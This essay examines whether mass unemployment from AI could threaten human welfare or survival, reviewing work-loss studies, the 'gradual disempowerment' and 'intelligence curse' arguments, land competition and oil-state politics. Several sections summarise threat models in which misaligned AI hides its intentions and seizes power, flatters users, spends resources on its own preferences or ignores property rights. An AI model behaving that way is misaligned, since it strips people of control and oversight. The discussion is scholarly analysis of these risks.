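About four in ten American adults have no job. They include retirees, students and stay-at-home parents, and most of them are not in despair.

Retirement is a useful comparison because it removes work without the stigma of unemployment. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko and colleagues used German survey data to follow people into retirement. Those who retired from a job were on average about as satisfied with life as before. Those who had been unemployed became considerably more satisfied. They still had no work, but nobody expected them to have a job any longer.

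Retirement may still carry some risk. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found in *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (2018) that deaths among American men rise by about 2 percent at 62, when they can first claim a Social Security pension. This increase is far smaller than the one after the Pennsylvania layoffs.

Most lottery winners keep working, so their experience is limited evidence about life without work. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners cut their annual earnings by only about $1,000 for every $100,000 won. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini later found that big winners were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade after winning. Unearned income evidently doesn't ruin most people, but these winners could choose whether to work, a choice that economically redundant people would not have.

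### The case for a life without paid work

The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and might work fifteen hours a week. He thought humanity's lasting problem would then be how to live well with so much freedom. He was unsure people would manage it, because he thought most of the idle rich of his day had failed. He meant the fifteen hours to satisfy the habit of working while people learned to do without it.

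People may need even fewer than fifteen hours of paid work a week to get the mental-health benefits of a job. In *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (2019), Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues examined a survey of about 70,000 people in Britain and found that up to eight hours a week was enough, and that longer hours brought no further benefit. The refugees' job took about seven and a half hours a week.

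In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse, because it puts them under a boss's control, takes over their time and often pays too little. He thinks that if people didn't need wages, they could find the things they value in work elsewhere, such as mastery, friendship and a sense of contributing. On this view, comparing unemployed people with employed people makes life without work look worse than it could be, because the unemployed are usually short of money and under pressure to find a job.

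Danaher sees a problem that Keynes did not have to face. If machines can do every job, they can also do the research, the campaigning and much of the caring that people might take up instead. An amateur astronomer may enjoy her hobby less if software finds every comet before she can. Danaher suggests that people could pursue achievement in games, in the broad sense of activities where players try to overcome obstacles they have chosen. He takes games much more seriously than Harari, who paired them with drugs.

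This works well for mastery, since chess players still train for years although software beats them all. It works less well for contribution. The refugees believed their tally sheets would help someone, and the men's work gave their families a reason to value them that winning a game might not. Raising children, looking after friends and running a village choir would still meet real needs, so a life without paid work could include more than games. But people who want to be needed by strangers would have fewer opportunities.

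### Would the harm persist if almost nobody worked?

Part of the harm depends on whether other people have jobs. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), Andrew Clark found that unemployed men in Britain were less unhappy if they had an unemployed partner or lived in a region with high unemployment. Jahoda and colleagues likewise suspected that despair might set in sooner where some people kept their jobs.

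Being out of step with the neighbours doesn't seem to explain all of the harm, because work also mattered where few people had it. In Marienthal, most families had nobody in work, and most were resigned. In the Rohingya camps, only 11 percent of participants had worked in the previous month, but a small job still helped.

The evidence from German pensioners suggests an explanation: losing work seems to hurt because people are failing to do what is expected of them. That expectation can last for years after the jobs are gone. Men in Marienthal and in the camps still thought of themselves as breadwinners. A pension removes the expectation at once, but most pensioners can also look back on decades of work.

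No study can show how people would fare if they had never expected to have a job. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* attributes the need for an imposed timetable partly to upbringing, since kindergartens and schools accustom children to one long before they start work. People brought up differently might not need it. An essay competition about the future, held for young people in Marienthal, gives less reason for hope. Apprentices described specific plans for their trades, while those without work wrote about socialism or world revolution and said nothing about their own lives. However, only fifteen people entered, and those without work were also poor.

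If almost nobody worked, the shame of not working would probably fade over a generation or so, but people would probably still need to be useful to someone. A long period in which only half the population had jobs could be worse than one in which hardly anyone did, because the half without them would still feel they had failed.

### How bad, how common and how lasting?

The Pennsylvania figures give a rough upper limit for deaths, provided that people still have enough to live on. If every American worker lost 1.5 years of life, life expectancy would fall from about 79 to between 77 and 78. The Covid-19 pandemic cut life expectancy by 2.4 years between 2019 and 2021, and most of that loss had been recovered by 2023. Deaths on this scale would be a disaster, but they would be far too few to threaten the survival of the population.

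Psychological harm would be much more common. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined several hundred studies in *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009) and found psychological problems in 34 percent of unemployed people, compared with 16 percent of people with jobs. If America's 160 million workers all lost their jobs and the same gap held, about 29 million more of them would have such problems. Losing work alone would do less harm than that, because the gap also reflects poverty and people who lost their jobs because they were already ill. Even with those effects included, most unemployed people did not have psychological problems.

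Unemployed people usually recover when they find a job, but economically redundant people could not find one. They would need some other way to be useful, and the Rohingya experiment suggests that it need not be work any employer would pay for. Researchers invented the refugees' job for the experiment, yet most of the workers were willing to do an extra week of it unpaid.

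## When would mass redundancy threaten human survival, and not only living standards?

Mass redundancy would threaten human survival only if people lost their other income as well as their wages, had no way to make anyone support them, and could not undo the change in time. If any of these conditions were not met, people would face hardship or dependence rather than extinction. The hardest case to classify is a future in which everyone lives well but nobody can change anything.

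### Four outcomes and the steps between them

| Outcome | Can most people meet their needs? | Can they change the arrangement? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful transition | Many can't, for years or decades | Yes | No |
| Lasting comfortable dependence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lasting dependence without influence | Yes, while support continues | No | Disputed |
| Loss of the means to live | No | No | Yes, if nearly everyone dies or the survivors can never recover |

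*The AI Risk Spectrum* classifies mass unemployment and the unrest that might follow as "catastrophic" but not existential risks. It defines catastrophic risks as those that could affect about 10 percent of the world's population or more.

Many pensioners already live in comfortable dependence. They earn no wages, but they vote, and politicians who cut their pensions take a risk. The situation would be different if the payments continued but votes stopped mattering. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts that as permanent disempowerment if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of getting it back. Dependence alone is not enough, because people delegate decisions all the time and can usually take them back.

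Four things would have to happen for redundancy to cost people the means to live:

- Human labour loses its value. If some essential work always needs people, or customers keep paying for human service, many people can still earn a living.
- No other income replaces wages. If dividends, rents or public payments do, people lose their jobs but not their livelihoods.
- People can't compel anyone to support them. If they can still vote a government out or bring a city to a halt, they can demand a new income when the old one fails.
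- Nobody can reverse the change. If somebody can, even a famine is a disaster from which the survivors recover.

If each of these had an even chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. But if losing their income also made people politically weak, the last two might each be 90 percent likely once the first two had happened, and the chance of all four would be about 20 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why so much of the debate is about whether one loss leads to the next.

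### How losing work could cost people control

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that it does in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). A conference version, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) titled *Position*, makes the same case. They use "gradual disempowerment" for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours sets out their six claims in *Gradual disempowerment*, which amount to this:

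1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve human interests fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, these systems will serve people less well.
4. AI may also pursue an institution's goals more ruthlessly than human staff would, which makes any conflict between those goals and human interests worse.
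5. A system that stops serving people can pull others after it, as when rich companies gain influence over governments.
6. People could therefore lose influence over all of these systems, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The second claim contrasts explicit control, such as voting, with the implicit alignment that comes from people being needed. In a remote mining town, for example, safety laws and a union contract explicitly control the mining company. But the company also needs its miners alive and fit, so it might pay for a clinic and clean water even if nobody forced it to. Once machines dig the ore, the laws still apply, but the company no longer has a self-interested reason to keep the clinic open, even if its managers are no crueller than before. Harari made the same argument about elites that no longer need soldiers and workers.

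A less obvious effect is that harmful cultural ideas could spread further. Ideas that led a group to stop working or raising children used to weaken the group, which limited how far those ideas spread. If AI did the work, a society could adopt ideas that harmed its members without becoming poorer. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson disputes much of the broader argument but calls this "a great point".

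These changes could reinforce one another. AI companies might use their profits to lobby against limits on automation, and AI-generated media might persuade people that such limits are old-fashioned. People who objected might have less money to organise. Reversing these changes could also become difficult. 80,000 Hours imagines a company board that overrules its AI and watches the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. It also imagines officials who no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

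Jedlička (2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*) objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. Voters who still had power could, for example, tax AI companies and spend the money on strengthening democratic institutions. In the scenario, society also slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies and changed how they were used. This is a good reason not to treat *Gradual Disempowerment* as a forecast. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because resistance has usually relied on strikes, votes and money, and redundancy would take away strikes and perhaps weaken the other two.

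Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but stay well off, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. An economy full of capable machines would be extremely rich, so it isn't obvious how anyone could starve.

### How machines could outbid people for land

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI activity could outbid people for land, energy and materials. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they have no economic or political power, and most starve within a few years after the world abandons agriculture.

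A rough calculation shows how expensive the land needed to feed a person could become. An American hectare of wheat brings in about $700 a year and contains enough calories for about 12 people. A hectare of solar panels can produce electricity worth around $30,000 a year. Solar panels haven't replaced farms because they are expensive to build and the grid can use only so much power at midday. Robots could make panels much cheaper, and AI could find a use for nearly all the power. If landowners could then charge $30,000 a year for any hectare, the land for one person's wheat would cost $2,500 a year. Most people in rich countries could pay that, but a worker on $1.80 a day, the lowest wage in the earlier example from Korinek and Suh's model, earns only about $660 a year. If electricity became ten times as valuable, the land would cost $25,000 a year per person, which most people in the world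 couldn't pay.

An AI economy that needed land for solar power would have reason to use deserts before farmland, since deserts get more sun and feed hardly anyone. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also mentions that an AI economy could operate entirely in space, where it would not compete for land on Earth. Governments can also reserve land for farming, and many already do. For competition over land to cause mass starvation, demand would have to be enormous and governments would have to let the highest bidder have the land.

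In a simple model from Song's *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation can make land more expensive or cheaper, depending on how much people spend on machine-made goods after the price of those goods falls. If the price halves and people buy one and a half times as much, they spend 25 percent less on those goods, and the money they save pushes up the price of land. If they buy three times as much, they spend more on the goods and land gets cheaper. But machines in this model need no land, so it leaves out the competition for land that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

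Song's model is more helpful on who ends up using the land. Suppose everyone spends half of what they have left after buying machine-made goods on land and half on other things. A group's share of the land in use is then the average of its share of land ownership and its share of other purchasing power. If AI-run firms had 99 percent of the other purchasing power but people still owned all the land, people would use 50.5 percent of it, because higher rents would make them richer too. If they owned only 10 percent, they would use 5.5 percent. High bids for land are therefore much more dangerous to tenants than to owners.

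### Can people live on capital?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that wages may fall below subsistence but still expect most people to become vastly better off. They have a stake in this because they wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. But they are right in their main point that whatever workers no longer receive in wages must go to somebody, and that people could live on investments, rent and public payments instead.

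Barnett and colleagues' model for this future is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce but most welfare benefits are open only to citizens. Qatari citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. After full automation, machines would fill the migrants' role and everyone else could live like the citizens. Barnett and colleagues also cite the decline of child labour. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work and societies built schools. Over a century, public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10 percent of national output to between 15 and 35 percent. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

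If they are right, the second step in the chain does not follow. The essay is convincing about how much a fully automated economy could provide, but less convincing about who would receive it. Qataris live well because their state owns a great deal of gas and chooses to share the proceeds with them. Children, similarly, have parents who want the best for them. Migrants in Qatar get much less from the same boom. A person with no capital and no generous state would be worse off than those migrants, who can at least sell their labor.

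Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They think this risk is quite small for citizens of rich democracies, where governments already redistribute a lot of income despite the wishes of the wealthy.

Many people own too little to live on investment returns if they lose their wages. The *World Inequality Report 2022* put the average wealth of the poorest half of the world's adults at about $4,100. Even a very high return of 20 percent a year would provide only $820, or about $2.25 a day, which is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3. Much of this wealth is in homes, land and livestock rather than in shares that would benefit from an AI boom. Even in the United States, about four in ten families owned no shares in 2022, including through retirement accounts.

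If rich countries shared the gains at home but not abroad, full automation could leave billions of people without enough to live on while Americans and Qataris prospered. The death toll might exceed that of any war or plague in history. Humanity would not go extinct, however, because the owners and their fellow citizens would survive. Everyone would die this way only if the owners lost their resources too.

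### How owners could lose out too

Property rights depend on enforcement. A worker who loses her savings can rebuild them from her wages, but someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them has no income left to rebuild with. Owners also need to hold the right assets during an upheaval. The leading AI companies stayed private for years while their value rose sharply, so most people had no way to buy their shares.

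*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* raises the more drastic possibility that sufficiently capable AI systems might ignore human property rights, seize all physical capital and set people's incomes at any level, "potentially at zero". Investments would not protect anyone from such a takeover, which the paper treats as a separate risk.

Davidson doubts that AI systems could come to hold most resources without seizing them, since someone can let AI run her whole business and still own the profits. He sees no competitive pressure to let AI systems own capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could easily create more of them, so competition might push wages down to the cost of compute, and governments could tax whatever was left.

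This is persuasive as long as the law keeps assigning AI's earnings to people. Even a small exception could matter over time. Suppose some AI-run foundations, whose money no person may spend, start with 1 percent of the world's wealth. They reinvest all their returns, so their wealth grows by 18 percent a year. People own the other 99 percent but spend part of their returns, so their wealth grows by 10 percent a year. The foundations would own about a quarter of the world's wealth after 50 years and about 92 percent after 100 years.

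After 50 years, people in this example are about 117 times as rich as at the start, so their disempowerment is relative. It becomes absolute only if they need something whose supply can't grow with the economy, such as land, and have let the foundations buy most of it. Countries could prevent this by limiting what such foundations may own, if they did so before the foundations gained much influence over the law.

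### Would faithful AI keep people in control?

Davidson's central criticism is that convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with what people want) or leave a small group in charge. He finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose control if their AI advisers were truthful. The advisers would warn them in advance, and only a few dozen people would have to agree on what to do. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

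Kulveit replied that it matters whom the AI is faithful to. A tax office's AI would probably serve the tax office, and a corporation's AI the corporation, rather than any particular person. People with formal power don't always have real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has little say over how the government uses it. Owners of AI companies might likewise be rich on paper without controlling much.

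The British example is awkward for him, because the kings lost their power in a way that was closer to a takeover than to a gradual slide. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and Parliament drove out James II.

A better reply is that competition could leave people without control even if AI does exactly what they ask. Suppose two rival groups each rely on AI. One asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The other asks for the same thing but insists that its members stay in charge. If each AI does as asked, the first group is likely to win because its AI has fewer restrictions, but its members may no longer be in charge. This could happen to companies or countries, but only if the rivals can't agree on limits and human supervision is a serious handicap. Davidson thinks agreement would be fairly easy because there are so few leading companies and countries.

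He tried to make the best case for the opposing view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers. Their AIs are not perfectly aligned, but none of them plots against anyone. People prefer AI that flatters them and gives them an advantage over others. They come to accept that AI sometimes spends resources on its own preferences, and they stop asking what will happen in 20 years. Those who insist on truthful AI and human control fall behind.

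*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) states similar ideas mathematically. In its model, people's efforts to keep AI aligned are spread over more and more systems, until each gets too little correction to stay aligned. If the AI population can also outgrow the human one without help, humans go extinct. Free riding can have the same result, because everyone benefits from other people's efforts to favour aligned AI, even if they make none themselves. The theorems prove only that extinction follows from these assumptions, which could be wrong. For example, if aligned AI systems could correct new ones, more AI would not necessarily mean less correction.

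### Is comfortable powerlessness an existential catastrophe?

If people stayed healthy and rich but lost all say over the future, the answer would depend partly on what took over their decisions. 80,000 Hours points out that some versions could look like utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI. In others, AI systems without conscious experience replace people, or digital agents compete so fiercely that the future loses most of its value. Ord's concept of an unrecoverable dystopia would cover the bad versions but fits the good ones poorly, because people in them might have a better future than they could have made for themselves.

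Davidson goes further and says it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI, since human leaders are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) more cautiously suggests that humanity might keep control over what it cares about without directly controlling AI. Similarly, a patient under anaesthetic doesn't control the surgeon, but she chose the operation and can choose another hospital next time. The comparison would fail if people gave AI control and could never choose again.

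*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. Under domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. Under incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. Under disenfranchisement, AI mainly determines humanity's future. Disenfranchised people could still live comfortably, so whether disenfranchisement is a catastrophe depends on whether self-government matters for its own sake or only because it protects people's other interests.

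People who hold the second view still have a reason to worry, because comfort may not last without influence. A population that can't enforce its support would need every later ruler, human or machine, to keep providing it. If the chance of losing support were only 1 percent a year, the chance over a century would be about 63 percent. Permanent powerlessness should therefore count as an existential risk even for someone who wouldn't call it a catastrophe in itself. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the more extreme position that humans are unlikely to survive disempowerment for long, which is too confident if benevolent AI is possible at all.

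### How this differs from an AI takeover

In a takeover, misaligned AI systems seize power, perhaps suddenly and after hiding their intentions. A takeover could begin while nearly everyone still has a job, and a universal income would not stop it. In gradual disempowerment, people and institutions hand power to AI through a series of useful decisions, and the AI may follow its instructions throughout.

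Mass redundancy can also lead to violence or an AI takeover. The farmland scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* begins with land prices and ends with machines killing people who violently resist. An economy that ran without people would also be easier for AI to take over, because AI would already operate the power stations and factories. But if AI remained faithful to some group of people, that group would want to stay alive. Human extinction from redundancy alone, with no misaligned AI at any stage, therefore looks much less likely than a permanent oligarchy.

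### Unrest and war

Redundancy could also endanger humanity indirectly, by causing conflict. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread use of AI could lead to job losses that leave people unable to afford to survive. It explains how smaller disruptions could weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

The conflict might start before many people had lost their jobs. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI rather than by the AI itself. Workers who expected to lose their bargaining power would have a reason to use it while they still had it. A government that expected a rival to pull far ahead might also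 fight early.

Riots and revolutions have never come close to ending humanity, so turmoil from mass redundancy would threaten human survival only if it led to something deadlier, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.3 percent a year, and 20 years of turmoil doubled it, the chance of a war during those years would rise from about 6 percent to about 11 percent. If one such war in ten permanently wrecked civilisation, the turmoil would add about half a percentage point to existential risk. These inputs are guesses, and the true risk could be much lower or higher. Even a painful transition that would otherwise have ended well could add to the danger in this way.

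## Would states still look after citizens whose labour they do not need?

Rich democracies would probably keep looking after citizens whose labour they did not need, as long as elections decided who governed. Autocracies would have less reason to, unless they feared a revolt. The best evidence comes from states that live on oil money, which few of their citizens work to produce. Some of these states are generous to their citizens, while others leave most of them poor.

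### Why rulers came to need their people

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers gave their subjects rights largely because they needed money and men for war. A king could seize both, but peasants hid their grain, fled or rebelled, so bargaining was often easier. Rulers accepted parliaments that could refuse taxes, and later governments offered schools, pensions and votes. In 1918, for example, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men at 21, but to men who had served in the war at 19.

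*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, uses this history to argue that states would serve people less well once AI supplied the money, soldiers and officials.

Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, makes a similar argument by comparing revolts. The people behind the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions were vital to the economy but had no political power. Many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016 still had political power but feared losing their economic value, and Harari suggests they were trying to use that power before it was too late. He admits that technology's role in those votes is debatable. He also expects AI to make people easier to monitor just as they become less useful, so a government would lose less by ignoring them and have less reason to fear a revolt.

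But being needed has never guaranteed decent treatment. American planters needed the people they enslaved, and Stalin's government needed the peasants it starved in 1932 and 1933. People gain leverage only if they can withhold what the ruler needs. Not every right comes from a bargain over war or work, either. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Tilly's history is therefore good evidence that dependence helped ordinary people, but weaker evidence that rulers would abandon people they no longer needed.

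### The "intelligence curse"

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI with income from oil. A government that lives on income tax gains when its citizens are healthy, educated and well paid, so its spending on schools, roads and courts partly pays for itself. An oil-funded government needs only enough people to extract the oil and get it to port. Drago and Laine expect AGI to remove the incentive for governments and large companies to invest in people, as oil does for governments, and they call this the "intelligence curse".

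Drago and Laine argue that parents may well keep wanting human teachers, but somebody has to fund the schools, and the state would no longer get its money back through the pupils' future taxes. They also think a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind one that didn't. In *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, a shorter version of the argument published in TIME, they call work most people's "primary bargaining chip".

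They expect the curse to be worse with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to build up other industries, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks. AI might remove both reasons to invest in people.

### What AI would have to replace

States rely on their citizens for revenue, defence, administration and everyday compliance, and are vulnerable to strikes and revolts. AI would probably not end all of this reliance at once.

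Taxes on wages, including social security contributions, provide about half of tax revenue in the average rich country. Corporate taxes provided only 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Governments would stop depending on workers for revenue only if AI produced most of what the economy sells and they managed to tax the companies that owned it. Those companies might then gain the leverage that workers had lost, because a government that drew most of its money from a few firms would have strong reason not to offend them.

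Soldiers and police can refuse orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the troops he sent to parliament held back, and lawmakers voted against the decree within hours. To replace soldiers and police entirely, AI would have to fight, guard buildings and maintain its own equipment. But a ruler could benefit from replacing only some of them long before that. For the cost of 100,000 soldiers at $20,000 a year, he could pay 1,000 drone technicians $2 million each, and it is easier to keep 1,000 people loyal.

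Judges, tax inspectors and clerks can also delay an order, leak it or interpret it narrowly. AI would remove this check only if it did their work reliably and as the leadership wanted. Its makers could instead build it to refuse unlawful orders, which would preserve some of the check even without human officials.

Most people pay their taxes and obey the law without anyone forcing them. AI would have to make surveillance and punishment cheap enough to replace that cooperation. AI could also make cooperation less important, because a state that doesn't need people's taxes doesn't need them to fill in honest tax returns, as long as they don't interfere with it.

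Strikes would lose their force once machines could do the strikers' work. Revolt would be harder to rule out, since a crowd can block roads and storm ministries whether or not its members have jobs. To prevent it, a state would need AI that could identify the organisers early and control crowds without relying on people who might change sides. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with sufficiently advanced AI might manage this. Until then, people who could no longer strike effectively could still threaten to revolt, and in some oil states that threat has been enough to change how the government treated them.

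### What oil did to democracy

The claim that oil harms a country's politics is part of what researchers call the resource curse. The political scientist Michael Ross tested this claim across countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). One explanation he examined is the "rentier effect", in which a government with plenty of oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people demand less of a say in how they are governed.

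Hundreds of studies followed. In his review of them, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), Ross finds strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive. Since 1960, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy. An analysis combining 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy.

Oil's effect on democracy is moderate for most countries. Tsui (2011) estimates in *More Oil, Less Democracy* that discovering 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend three decades later. His summary for a general audience, *More oil, less democracy* (Naked Capitalism, 2011), puts the effect at about 15 points in countries that were not democracies and essentially zero in those that were. Fifteen points was roughly the difference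 between the scores of Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. If the effect is proportional to the size of the discovery, 10 billion barrels would lower the score by only a point or two.

Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that supports part of the explanation. Villagers monitored public officials more closely after a treatment that involved taxation, but not after one that involved a windfall. Citizens who pay no tax may therefore watch their government less carefully, even if its leaders are no worse than before.

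Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute the whole pattern. They point out that lasting, hard-to-measure differences between countries could explain both dictatorship and dependence on oil. When they tracked countries over time with data from 1800 to 2006, they found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to make a country less democratic.

Andersen and Ross reply that most of those two centuries are the wrong period to examine. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s, which gave leaders control of the money. Between 1960 and 1979, dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies, but after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as those with it. Andersen and Ross also found that Haber and Menaldo's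 result disappears once the model allows for a change around 1980.

This reply is convincing, though some critics still attribute the pattern to the history of the Middle East and North Africa. Countries whose oil is running out provide further evidence. Of 36 oil producers whose output fell for at least ten years, 33 had become more democratic a decade after their peak. Many other countries also became more democratic in those years, but after 15 years these producers had gained about 9 percentage points more than the general trend.

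AI income is currently more like oil income before the nationalisations of the 1970s, because private companies own the leading AI systems. As long as that continues, the companies may gain more political power than the politicians who tax them. If a government took over the industry, its leaders would control the money directly, and the oil evidence would apply more closely.

Some studies find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, and others find no effect. A few suggest that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions but harms poor ones with weak institutions. In the United States and elsewhere, oil money and similar windfalls have tended to keep elected local officials in office longer. Voters may have been pleased with what the money bought, or the officials may have become harder to remove.

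### Why Oman built schools and Equatorial Guinea did not

A dictatorship can feed, house and educate people, so a low democracy score doesn't show that a government neglects them. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares two autocracies that each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's small circle kept the money.

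Oman had not always been generous. In 1968 its sultan, Said, spent 75 percent of his budget on defence, 1.3 percent on health and 0.8 percent on education. He believed that schools bred rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". A leftist uprising still began in the south in 1965, and by 1970 a second movement was organising attacks in the north. Said's son Qaboos and his British backers then removed him and started building schools, increasing the number from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973.

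Oman had the same oil and the same ruling family before and after the coup, so neither can explain the change. Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers with oil money provide welfare when a movement with mass support threatens to overthrow them. In a worldwide comparison, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in oil-rich countries that had faced such a threat than in those that had not. They found no consistent improvement where the rebels wanted only to secede, or where the government had no oil money.

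Saudi Arabia shows how quickly a government's support for its citizens can change. In early 2011, when protesters overthrew the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, the king announced about $130 billion of extra spending on wages, housing and benefits. In 2020, when oil was cheap, the government tripled value-added tax to 15 percent. Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019), in *Refinancing the Rentier State*, describe similar reforms across the Gulf, where governments have been adding taxes and cutting benefits that supported citizens for generations. Most of those citizens could not stop the cuts by voting. Kuwait was an exception, because its elected parliament repeatedly delayed new taxes and benefit cuts until the emir suspended it in May 2024. Since 2024, Kuwait's government has also revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, ending their claim to benefits.

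A ruler who fears conflict also has reason to share a lot rather than a little. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that sharing a large portion of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but sharing a small portion can trigger it. It also finds that direct payments to people prevent conflict best.

All this is bad news for people living under an autocrat with advanced AI. Oman's government provided schools because people could still overthrow it. If AI made revolt hopeless, rulers would lose the main motive for providing welfare that Eibl and Hertog identify. Eibl and Hertog do expect welfare to outlast the original threat, partly because cutting it gives opponents a cause to unite around. But that risk would protect people only while opponents could still organise.

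### Did good institutions have to come first?

| Place | Government when the oil money arrived | What residents have received | Can they vote out the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Stable democracy with little corruption | Public services and a large national savings fund | Yes |
| Alaska | Elected state government under US courts | A yearly cash dividend | Yes |
| Oman | Absolute monarchy | Schools and health care, but only after 1970 | No |
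| Equatorial Guinea | Dictatorship | Very little outside the ruling circle | No |

Earlier institutions seem to explain much of the difference between Norway and the two autocracies. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years, with working courts, a free press and an honest civil service. Voters could punish any politician who stole the oil money. Norway's savings fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Institutions explain less about the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, since neither country's ruler had to win elections.

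Norway is only a partial test of the "intelligence curse". Most Norwegian adults work and pay income tax, and money from its oil fund covers only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget. The state still needs its citizens' work, as every democracy so far has.

Alaska comes closer in one respect, because it abolished its income tax in 1980 and began paying every resident a dividend from its oil fund two years later. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022. His successor won office in 2018 after promising to restore it in full, but in most years since, the legislature has paid less than the traditional formula would give. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025. Voters have therefore kept the dividend but have not been able to set its size, mainly because larger payments would have meant new taxes or worse services.

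### Would votes be enough?

Voting doesn't depend on having a job. If most people became redundant, they would still be most of the electorate, and no party could win by promising to starve them. Tsui's finding that oil did no measurable harm to existing democracies supports this, as does Norway's experience with oil. This voting power is the best reason to doubt that the "intelligence curse" would be universal.

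But elections matter only if the loser leaves office. At present, a president who cancelled an election would need soldiers to enforce the decision, officials to carry it out and workers to keep essential services running. The South Korean president's attempt to impose martial law in 2024 failed partly because too few of these people cooperated. If AI did all of this work and obeyed the president, he could break the law much more easily. Harari suspects that such a government might not need to cancel elections, because AI could manipulate voters well enough to keep it in power.

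### Why pensioners are a misleading comparison

States give children and pensioners a great deal of support without needing their labour, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they would do the same for other citizens. Almost every voter expects to grow old, so a 50-year-old who votes for generous pensions is protecting her own future income. Pensioners can also say that they paid in for decades. Children have parents who vote, and governments expect the children to pay taxes later.

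Adults who have never been able to work are a closer match than retirees to people made redundant by AI, and they often get much less. In the United States, Supplemental Security Income supports disabled and elderly people who have little other income. Its maximum federal payment to an individual in 2026 is $994 a month, about three-quarters of the official poverty line. The average retired worker gets about $2,000 a month from Social Security. American voters still support people who can't work, but they have been far more generous to retirees, a group they expect to join.

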